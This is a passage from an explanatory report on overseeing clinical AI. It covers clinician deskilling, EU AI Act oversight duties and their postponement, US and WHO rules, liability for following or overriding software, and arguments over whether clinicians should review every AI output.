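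The outcome was the *adenoma detection rate*, the share of examinations in which the doctor finds at least one adenoma, a growth that can turn into cancer. It fell from 28.4 percent of 795 examinations to 22.4 percent of 648, a drop of 6.0 percentage points (95 percent confidence interval, 1.6 to 10.5). If AI caused the drop, doctors who had got used to the software were missing growths they would previously have found.

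The study was observational, so something else may have changed. The centres did 1,382 examinations in the second period, including those with AI, up from 795 in the first. Busier doctors may have looked less carefully. The patients may also have differed, although the researchers adjusted for some characteristics.

Another reason for caution is that doctors found adenomas in 25.3 percent of examinations with AI, below the 28.4 percent they had found unaided before the system arrived, even though AI usually raises detection in trials. Either the doctors had lost so much ability within three months that AI could not make up for it, or the later patients had fewer adenomas or more hurried examinations. The second explanation seems at least as likely, and it would also account for part of the fall in unaided detection.

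Even if the effect is real, it might not be a loss of skill. Three months is a short time for a doctor who has done 2,000 examinations to forget what an adenoma looks like. She may have got into the habit of waiting for the software to mark something, and that habit could disappear after a few weeks without it. A study could separate these explanations if it randomised doctors to work with or without AI, kept their workload the same, and followed both groups after removing the AI.

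### Whether the lost skill would matter

Clinicians can safely lose some skills. In *Will AI make doctors better—or make them less skilled?* (Tanner, 2026), Nabil Chehade, a surgeon and executive at MetroHealth in Cleveland, recalls worrying that young surgeons trained in keyhole and robotic surgery wouldn't know how to open the abdomen when something went wrong. He says that fifteen or twenty years later, they can treat many of those complications without opening it. Eric Poon of Duke Health takes the possibility of deskilling more seriously and wants hospitals to decide which skills clinicians need to keep.

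Chehade's example works because better technology replaced the fallback. A nurse who can no longer tell that a grey, sweating man is seriously ill has lost the skill she needs to notice the software's mistake, yet the hospital still relies on her to notice it. By contrast, a doctor who gets worse at formatting a discharge letter has lost little. When a hospital protects a step because the software lacks a decisive cue, it should therefore also protect the skill that step requires.

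### Keeping unaided practice

Diaz (2026), in *Hospitals face a new AI dilemma*, reports that some hospitals are adding safeguards to preserve physicians' skills and independent judgement. Banner Health, an American hospital group, scrutinises every AI tool before trainees use it, according to Dyrda (2026), in *The AI blind spot reckoning in academic medicine*. Trainees are a sensible place to start because they may never acquire the skills that senior physicians already have. These accounts describe what hospitals intend and don't establish that the safeguards work.

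*Beyond Time Saved* recommends a more specific routine for doctors who use AI scribes. For about one note in 20, the doctor dictates or writes a brief version of her own before reading the AI's. Comparing the two can reveal what the scribe regularly leaves out, such as a patient's own explanation of his illness. A doctor who sees 20 patients a day would do this about once a day, and it would take perhaps five minutes. The paper also recommends checking the AI's note against memory after first consultations, serious diagnoses and conversations with families, because omissions matter most there.

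One note in 20 may be enough to audit a scribe, but doctors may need more practice than that to maintain a skill. In the Polish study, after AI was introduced, doctors still did 47 percent of their colonoscopies without it. If AI caused the fall in detection, working unaided almost half the time did not prevent it. Doctors probably also need feedback on what they missed when they practice.

Unaided practice can also put patients at risk. If AI helps doctors find adenomas, a patient whose doctor works without it that day is more likely to leave with one undetected. Simulation avoids this risk but takes staff away from patients. A triage nurse can practise on every patient by entering her own triage level before the software's suggestion appears. The patient still benefits from the software's advice, and the nurse learns how her judgement compares with it. If the department later tells her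 which patients needed intensive care, she also learns when she was right to disagree.

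## What regulators require and the dispute over the clinician as safeguard

A hospital can decide how much time nurses get for review and how often they practise without the software, but the law sets a minimum. In the European Union, that minimum will include trained overseers with authority to reject the software's output, although legislators have postponed this requirement until December 2027 at the earliest.

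### What the EU AI Act asks of vendors and hospitals

The Act divides duties between *providers*, the companies that develop AI systems, and *deployers*, the organisations that use them. A hospital that buys triage software is a deployer. The provider of a high-risk system must design it so that people can oversee it effectively while it is running. Under *Article 14*, the European Commission's online edition of the amended text, those people must be able to understand the system's limits, notice faults, interpret the output, override or ignore it, and stop the system safely.

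They must also be able to "remain aware" of automation bias, which the article names explicitly. A company might try to meet this duty with a warning in the manual. *Automation bias in the AI Act*, a legal analysis, discusses how hard the duty is to enforce and argues that the focus on providers neglects design and context as causes of the bias. Vendors don't control some of that context, such as how many patients a nurse has. Awareness also may not prevent many errors, since the physicians in Qazi's trial made many despite their AI training.

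The European Commission's *Article 26* sets out the hospital's own duties. The hospital must assign oversight to people with the necessary competence, training, authority and support. It must also monitor the system, keep its automatic logs for at least six months, and tell patients when a listed high-risk system helps make decisions about them. It must suspend use of the system if there is reason to think that using it as instructed may pose a risk to health, safety or fundamental rights. Adam Hart, the nurse who refused to start fluids, worked in the United States, but a European hospital with a high-risk sepsis tool would have to ask whether its nurses really have the authority to disregard a flag.

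Neither article mentions time. A lawyer could argue that a nurse with 20 seconds per suggestion lacks the "necessary support", or that her oversight isn't effective. But Article 26 leaves hospitals free to organise their own resources, so the argument might fail.

Article 14 sets a stricter check for one use, identifying people remotely, for instance by their faces. At least two competent people must separately verify a match before an organisation acts on it, with some exceptions for policing and border control. The article does not require this for a triage level.

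### Which clinical systems count as high-risk, and from when

The Act's list of high-risk uses, as reproduced in Statewatch's *Annex I*, includes "emergency healthcare patient triage systems". Osborne Clarke's *EU draft guidelines sharpen high-risk AI classification for medtech and digital health* (2026) is a law firm's summary of the European Commission's draft guidelines on how to read the list. Under the draft, software that ranks patients in an emergency department would be high-risk even if it makes no clinical assessment. Adding a clinician's review would not change this, because high-risk systems must have human oversight anyway. Appointment tools and software that transcribes emergency calls fall outside the triage category. The guidelines are not binding, and their final form may differ.

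Software also counts as high-risk if it is a medical device that an outside body must assess. A deterioration alert on a ward would more likely come under the Act this way. It is less clear whether a tool that drafts replies to patients is high-risk, because classification depends on the maker's intended purpose. A tool intended only to save typing may fall outside the high-risk rules, even though its drafts can contain a decision about urgency, as they did in Biro's experiment.

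The oversight duties were due to apply from 2 August 2026 for listed uses such as triage, and a year later for medical devices. The amending regulation, which entered into force on 27 July 2026 according to COBALT's *Digital Omnibus on AI*, moved these dates to 2 December 2027 for the listed uses and 2 August 2028 for medical devices. According to its text on EUR-Lex, the EU's legal database, the dates moved because technical standards and national authorities were not ready. Until then, hospitals have the EU's medical device law, which, as *The AI Act and the MDR post-market requirements for semiautonomous AI SaMD* points out, contains no specific duty of human oversight.

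Some software will have more time to comply. If a type of system is lawfully on the market before its deadline, the vendor can keep selling it without new obligations until the design changes significantly, although the Act sets a separate deadline for systems that public authorities use. The amendments also clarify that the duty to train staff requires hospitals to support their staff's understanding of AI, but not to guarantee that any individual reaches a particular level.

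The delay may not harm patients. *The EU AI Act* cites an EU study in which only 26 percent of hospital representatives felt ready for the new obligations. A hospital could use the extra months to find out how many errors its reviewers catch, though the postponement doesn't require it to.

### American rules and WHO guidance

Under the US 21st Century Cures Act of 2016, some decision-support software is not a medical device, so it does not need clearance from the Food and Drug Administration (FDA). To qualify, the software must, among other conditions, let clinicians independently review the basis for its recommendations, so that they do not have to rely mainly on the recommendations themselves. In Europe, by contrast, a review step does not take triage software out of the high-risk category.

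The FDA revised its guidance on this exemption in January 2026. It now intends not to enforce the device rules for software that offers a single recommendation when only one option is clinically appropriate, provided the software meets the other conditions. In the 2022 version, the FDA expected a list of options and warned about automation bias in urgent decisions, when a clinician has little time to review anything. The exemption depends on what the software allows clinicians to review, and a vendor doesn't have to show that clinicians in busy departments review it.

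The World Health Organization (WHO) issues guidance rather than law. *What Does It Mean for a Medical AI System to Be Right?* (Gitau, 2026) quotes the WHO's principle of human autonomy, which holds that "the final decision should remain with humans". This principle rules out a triage system that nobody can overrule, but gives hospitals little help in deciding which reviews deserve most of a nurse's time.

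Some American states require a professional to make or approve certain decisions. Since January 2025, health insurers in California may not let AI alone deny, delay or change care on grounds of medical necessity; a physician or another qualified professional has to decide. An Illinois law passed in August 2025 bars AI from making independent therapeutic decisions in psychotherapy and from producing treatment plans that a licensed professional has not reviewed and approved.

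| Rule | Clinical tasks it names | What it reserves for people |
|---|---|---|
| EU AI Act | Emergency triage | Oversight, with the ability to override and stop the system |
| FDA exemption | None in particular | The opportunity to review the basis for a recommendation |
| WHO guidance | None in particular | The final decision |
| California law | Refusing, delaying or changing care as medically unnecessary | The decision |
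| Illinois law | Therapeutic decisions and treatment plans | The decision, or approval of a plan |

None of these rules requires a hospital to measure what share of the software's errors its reviewers catch. An Illinois therapist who approves forty treatment plans in an afternoon may well comply. Regulators would also need a way to measure this. *How to Test for Compliance with Human Oversight Requirements in AI Regulation?* (2025) warns that traditional compliance testing can't easily handle the Act's requirement for effective oversight. A regulator can check that a stop button works, but would need to do something like plant errors to find out whether anyone would press it in time.

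### What research on human and AI teams measures

Researchers have not filled this gap. *Human-AI Collaboration in Healthcare* (Strong, Rogers and colleagues, 2026) reviewed 140 studies published between January 2015 and October 2025. Diagnostic interpretation, such as reading scans, was the subject of 88 studies, and only 20 concerned screening or triage. The results favoured people working with AI in 121 of the 140 studies, but the outcomes ranged from accuracy to user acceptance, and the review did not formally assess the risk of bias.

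Patient safety came up as a concern in 31 studies and accountability in 27, but researchers rarely made either part of the main evaluation. Of the 57 studies that measured trust, 41 used clinicians' own reports. Only 17 observed what clinicians did, and 6 measured whether clinicians' trust matched how often the software was right. A hospital could learn from dozens of these studies that clinicians like a tool, but not whether they would notice its mistakes.

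The gap is particularly clear for drafts and other paperwork. In all 11 studies of administrative work, a person had to review and sign off on the output. Nine gathered opinions or observations about the tool, and four checked the quality of the output against an external standard. Strong and colleagues warn that such systems can create hidden checking work and encourage reviewers to approve output passively.

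Researchers also have few ways to compare trial records by the order in which people and AI contributed, or by how much oversight people exercised, according to *Defining and Categorising Human-AI Interactions in Clinical Trials* (2026). The paper cites a finding that only 2.4 percent of clinical AI studies in one recent year were randomised trials.

### Liability for following or overriding advice

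The law on oversight leaves clinicians with the question of who will take the blame for a mistake. *Clinician in the loop* (Toro-Tobon, 2026) describes a doctor who examines a thyroid lump by ultrasound and thinks it is a harmless cyst, but the software marks it as highly suspicious. If she follows the software, the patient may have a needless biopsy. If she overrules it, she has to document her reasons and reassure the patient, and she may be liable for a delayed diagnosis if the lump turns out to be cancer.

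Suppose the software flags 100 patients with lumps like this, and 2 of them have cancer. A doctor who follows every warning sends 98 people for a biopsy they didn't need, but few of them will sue. If she overrules every warning, the 2 with cancer may sue, and each has a record showing that the software was right. She may therefore find it legally safer to order a biopsy even when she correctly judges that most of these patients are better off without one.

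Mock jurors have reacted this way. Bernstein and colleagues (2025) gave US adults an invented case against a radiologist who had missed a brain bleed. When no AI was involved, 56 percent sided with the patient. This rose to 73 percent when AI had found the bleed and the radiologist had disagreed, but was 50 percent when the AI had missed it too. When jurors in the disagreement case also learned how often the AI's warnings were false, only about half sided with the patient. The participants were answering a survey and had not heard days of evidence, so the percentages won't predict verdicts. They do suggest that a hospital should keep records of its software's false alarms, which could help defend a clinician who overruled the software for good reasons.

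Clinicians can also be liable for following bad advice. In a malpractice case, a US court generally asks what a reasonably competent clinician would have done, and the software's suggestion does not settle that question. If a nurse accepts the software's suggested triage level of 3 for a man who is visibly grey and sweating, a lawyer can ask why she ignored what she saw.

Patients may also have a claim against the company. The EU's revised Product Liability Directive, which member states must apply from December 2026, treats software as a product, so a patient can seek compensation for harm caused by a defect without proving that the maker was careless. But it may be hard to tell whether the defect or the clinician's acceptance of the faulty output caused the harm. Gitau considers the division of responsibility between clinician, developer and institution unresolved, both legally and philosophically.

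### Should a clinician approve everything?

One answer is to keep the clinician responsible and require her approval each time. *AI vs doctors* (Carvalho, Madden and Paramsothy, 2025) discusses the promise of new diagnostic software but treats a human in the loop as imperative. Medical Brief reports that the AI framework from Medical Protection, which defends doctors against claims, emphasises supervision and sign-off by a clinician.

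Critics sometimes understate the case for this. A clinician can explain a decision to a patient, apologise for it and lose her licence over it, none of which software can do. A universal rule also means that no one has to guess in advance which outputs are dangerous. Patients seem to want this oversight too. In an international survey cited by *Artificial Intelligence in Gastroenterology*, 92.3 percent of patients considered a specialist's oversight of AI in endoscopy necessary.

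Those patients presumably expected the specialist to look. *Who's really in the loop?* (Abulibdeh, 2026, *The Lancet*) argues that time pressure, automation bias and institutional constraints often reduce oversight to cursory approval, which reassures people more than it protects them. A patient can blame a clinician who signs a draft without reading it, but the signature doesn't make the draft safer.

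Supporters can reply that hospitals should improve the conditions for review instead of abandoning it. Duke Health's *Meaningful oversight of medical AI beyond human in the loop* summarises a commentary that names four conditions: knowledge of the system, time to assess its output, authority to challenge it, and a practical ability to intervene. This is a good standard for reviewing a triage level, but applying it to every output could take more time than a nurse has, however well the hospital trains her.

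Accountability may not require someone to approve every output, either. *Institutional Approval Is Not Public Authorization* recommends that patients be able to find out who is answerable for an important AI-assisted decision, ask a person to reconsider it, and obtain a remedy if it harms them. A hospital could offer all three without asking a nurse to approve every contact detail that software copied from an identity card.

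### Concentrating attention on risky transitions

Zhai's opinion article *From digital servitude to AI residents* (November 2026) starts from the attention that clinicians lose to fragmented systems and repetitive digital work. It proposes an "AI Resident", an agent that follows set protocols to prepare low-risk work and links that work to its sources. Clinicians would supervise the agent, and the workflow would deliberately slow them down at *high-risk transitions*. For example, the agent might assemble the papers for a patient's transfer to another ward, but a doctor would have to decide for herself whether the patient is well enough to go.

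This approach is appealing because it treats attention as limited. Asking staff to check every output with the same care encourages them to give all of them too little. A doctor who no longer assembles the papers also has more time to examine the patient. Other doctors draw similar boundaries. KevinMD's *Agentic AI in medicine moving beyond ChatGPT* (2026) supports using agents for clerical work but opposes ever letting them act independently in a resuscitation or take final authority over high-risk prescriptions.

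Somebody has to decide what counts as low-risk, and routine work can contain dangerous mistakes. For example, a request for a painkiller can come from a woman with a blood clot. Some of the worst failures also involve no transition. When a patient slowly gets worse at 3 a.m. and no alert goes off, there is no point at which the software could slow anyone down.

Task analysis and random samples of the delegated work can reduce the first problem, and scheduled bedside checks can reduce the second. These remedies take time, and the article offers an argument rather than trial evidence. But hospitals already ration attention, usually by letting whoever is on shift skim what they can't read in full. Choosing openly where to accept a lighter check seems better, because the hospital can then test the choice and change it.

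### Moving more of the burden to developers and hospitals

Other critics argue that all of these arrangements expect too much of the clinician. In the *JAMA* commentary *The limits of clinician vigilance as an AI safety bulwark*, Adler-Milstein, Redelmeier and Wachter (2024) argue that human vigilance is unreliable and propose designs to support it. Toro-Tobon goes further, arguing that "clinician in the loop" shifts responsibility for AI safety from developers to doctors. The arrangement assumes that clinicians who are already short of time can care for patients and also detect the errors of systems whose workings they can't see.

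Each party could instead be responsible for what it controls. *Artificial Intelligence in Gastroenterology* proposes that developers define the intended use, document limitations and validate updates. Hospitals would test the system locally, train staff, monitor results and respond to incidents, and the clinician would remain responsible for interpreting the output for her patient. This division makes sense because a nurse can notice that a patient looks ill but can't discover that last month's update made the software worse for elderly patients.

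A study of 64 public Reddit threads, *Oversight asymmetry in AI-assisted clinical documentation*, describes how a reviewer can be formally responsible for a document without having the knowledge, time or authority to check it. The contributors were mostly discussing patient discharge, not AI, so the study supports the idea but doesn't show how common the problem is with AI drafts.

In its 2022 position statement, the American Nurses Association says that AI should support nurses' knowledge and judgement, not replace them, and that nurses remain accountable for their own decisions. National Nurses United, the largest US nurses' union, wants nurses to be free to override AI, to have a say in whether and how hospitals introduce it, and to see it shown to be safe before it is used on patients. European staff have a weaker right under Article 26, which requires employers to inform workers and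 their representatives before using a high-risk system but not to obtain their agreement. A union has an interest in protecting jobs as well as patients, which is a reason to check its claims about particular tools, but that interest doesn't make the right to overrule a wrong suggestion any less valuable.

Spreading responsibility has its own danger, because each party may assume that another will catch the problem. It could also weaken the last check before the patient. A developer in another city cannot see that the man with stomach pain is grey, so the nurse should not think of his triage level as the vendor's responsibility.

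But the clinician can share responsibility with the vendor and the hospital without reviewing less carefully. The vendor can answer for errors that testing should have found, the hospital for giving her more to review than her shift allowed, and the clinician for what she could reasonably have noticed in the time she had. Each would need written duties, and somebody would have to check that they carry them out. Otherwise the clinician will probably keep taking the blame by default, because her name is on the record.

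### Letting AI act alone where people add nothing

The remaining proposal is to remove the clinician from some decisions. According to eMarketer's *Doctors and AI advocates clash over who should make clinical decisions*, proponents including the investor Vinod Khosla, the health technology executive Neal Khosla and the oncologist Ezekiel Emanuel argue that keeping people in the loop may make care worse, because AI alone could outperform both physicians and physicians who use AI. *Why are humans still in the loop with advancing AI capabilities?* (2026) notes that AI alone has already done so in studies of complex medical reasoning, but acknowledges that these studies don't reflect the breadth or depth of clinical practice.

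The argument is partly arithmetic. A reviewer improves accuracy only if she corrects more outputs than she spoils:

e × d > (1 − e) × s

Here e is the share of outputs that are wrong, d is the share of those that the reviewer corrects, and s is the share of right outputs that she changes to wrong ones. Suppose she corrects 40 percent of the errors. If the software is wrong in 5 percent of cases, her review reduces the total number of errors only if she changes fewer than about 2.1 percent of the right outputs to wrong ones. If the software is wrong in only 1 percent of cases, that limit falls to about 0.4 percent. So as the software improves, a reviewer whose skill stays the same can start to add more errors than she removes.

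A few systems already work this way. In 2018, the FDA authorised software, now sold as LumineticsCore, that determines from photographs of the retina whether a patient with diabetes needs an eye specialist. Primary care clinics can use it without a doctor interpreting the images. In January 2026, Utah announced a pilot in which an AI system from the company Doctronic could renew certain prescriptions for long-term conditions. Physicians would review the first 250 renewals in each class of medicine before the system acted without them.

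In a survey by Sermo, a network for doctors, 99 percent wanted physicians to keep final authority over AI-assisted recommendations, and none thought AI should manage routine clinical decisions without oversight. Physicians have an obvious interest in keeping that authority, but they also have a good argument, because the studies that favour AI usually start from a complete written case, and somebody had to examine the patient to write it.

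That objection has much less force for a retinal photograph, because the software has all the information an eye doctor would get from the same image. The company behind LumineticsCore has also said that it accepts liability for the software's diagnostic errors, so someone is answerable to the patient for them. Neither condition holds for triage of the man with stomach pain. The record doesn't include the look of his skin or his one-word answers, and if the hospital removed the nurse, nobody would be in a position to notice them.
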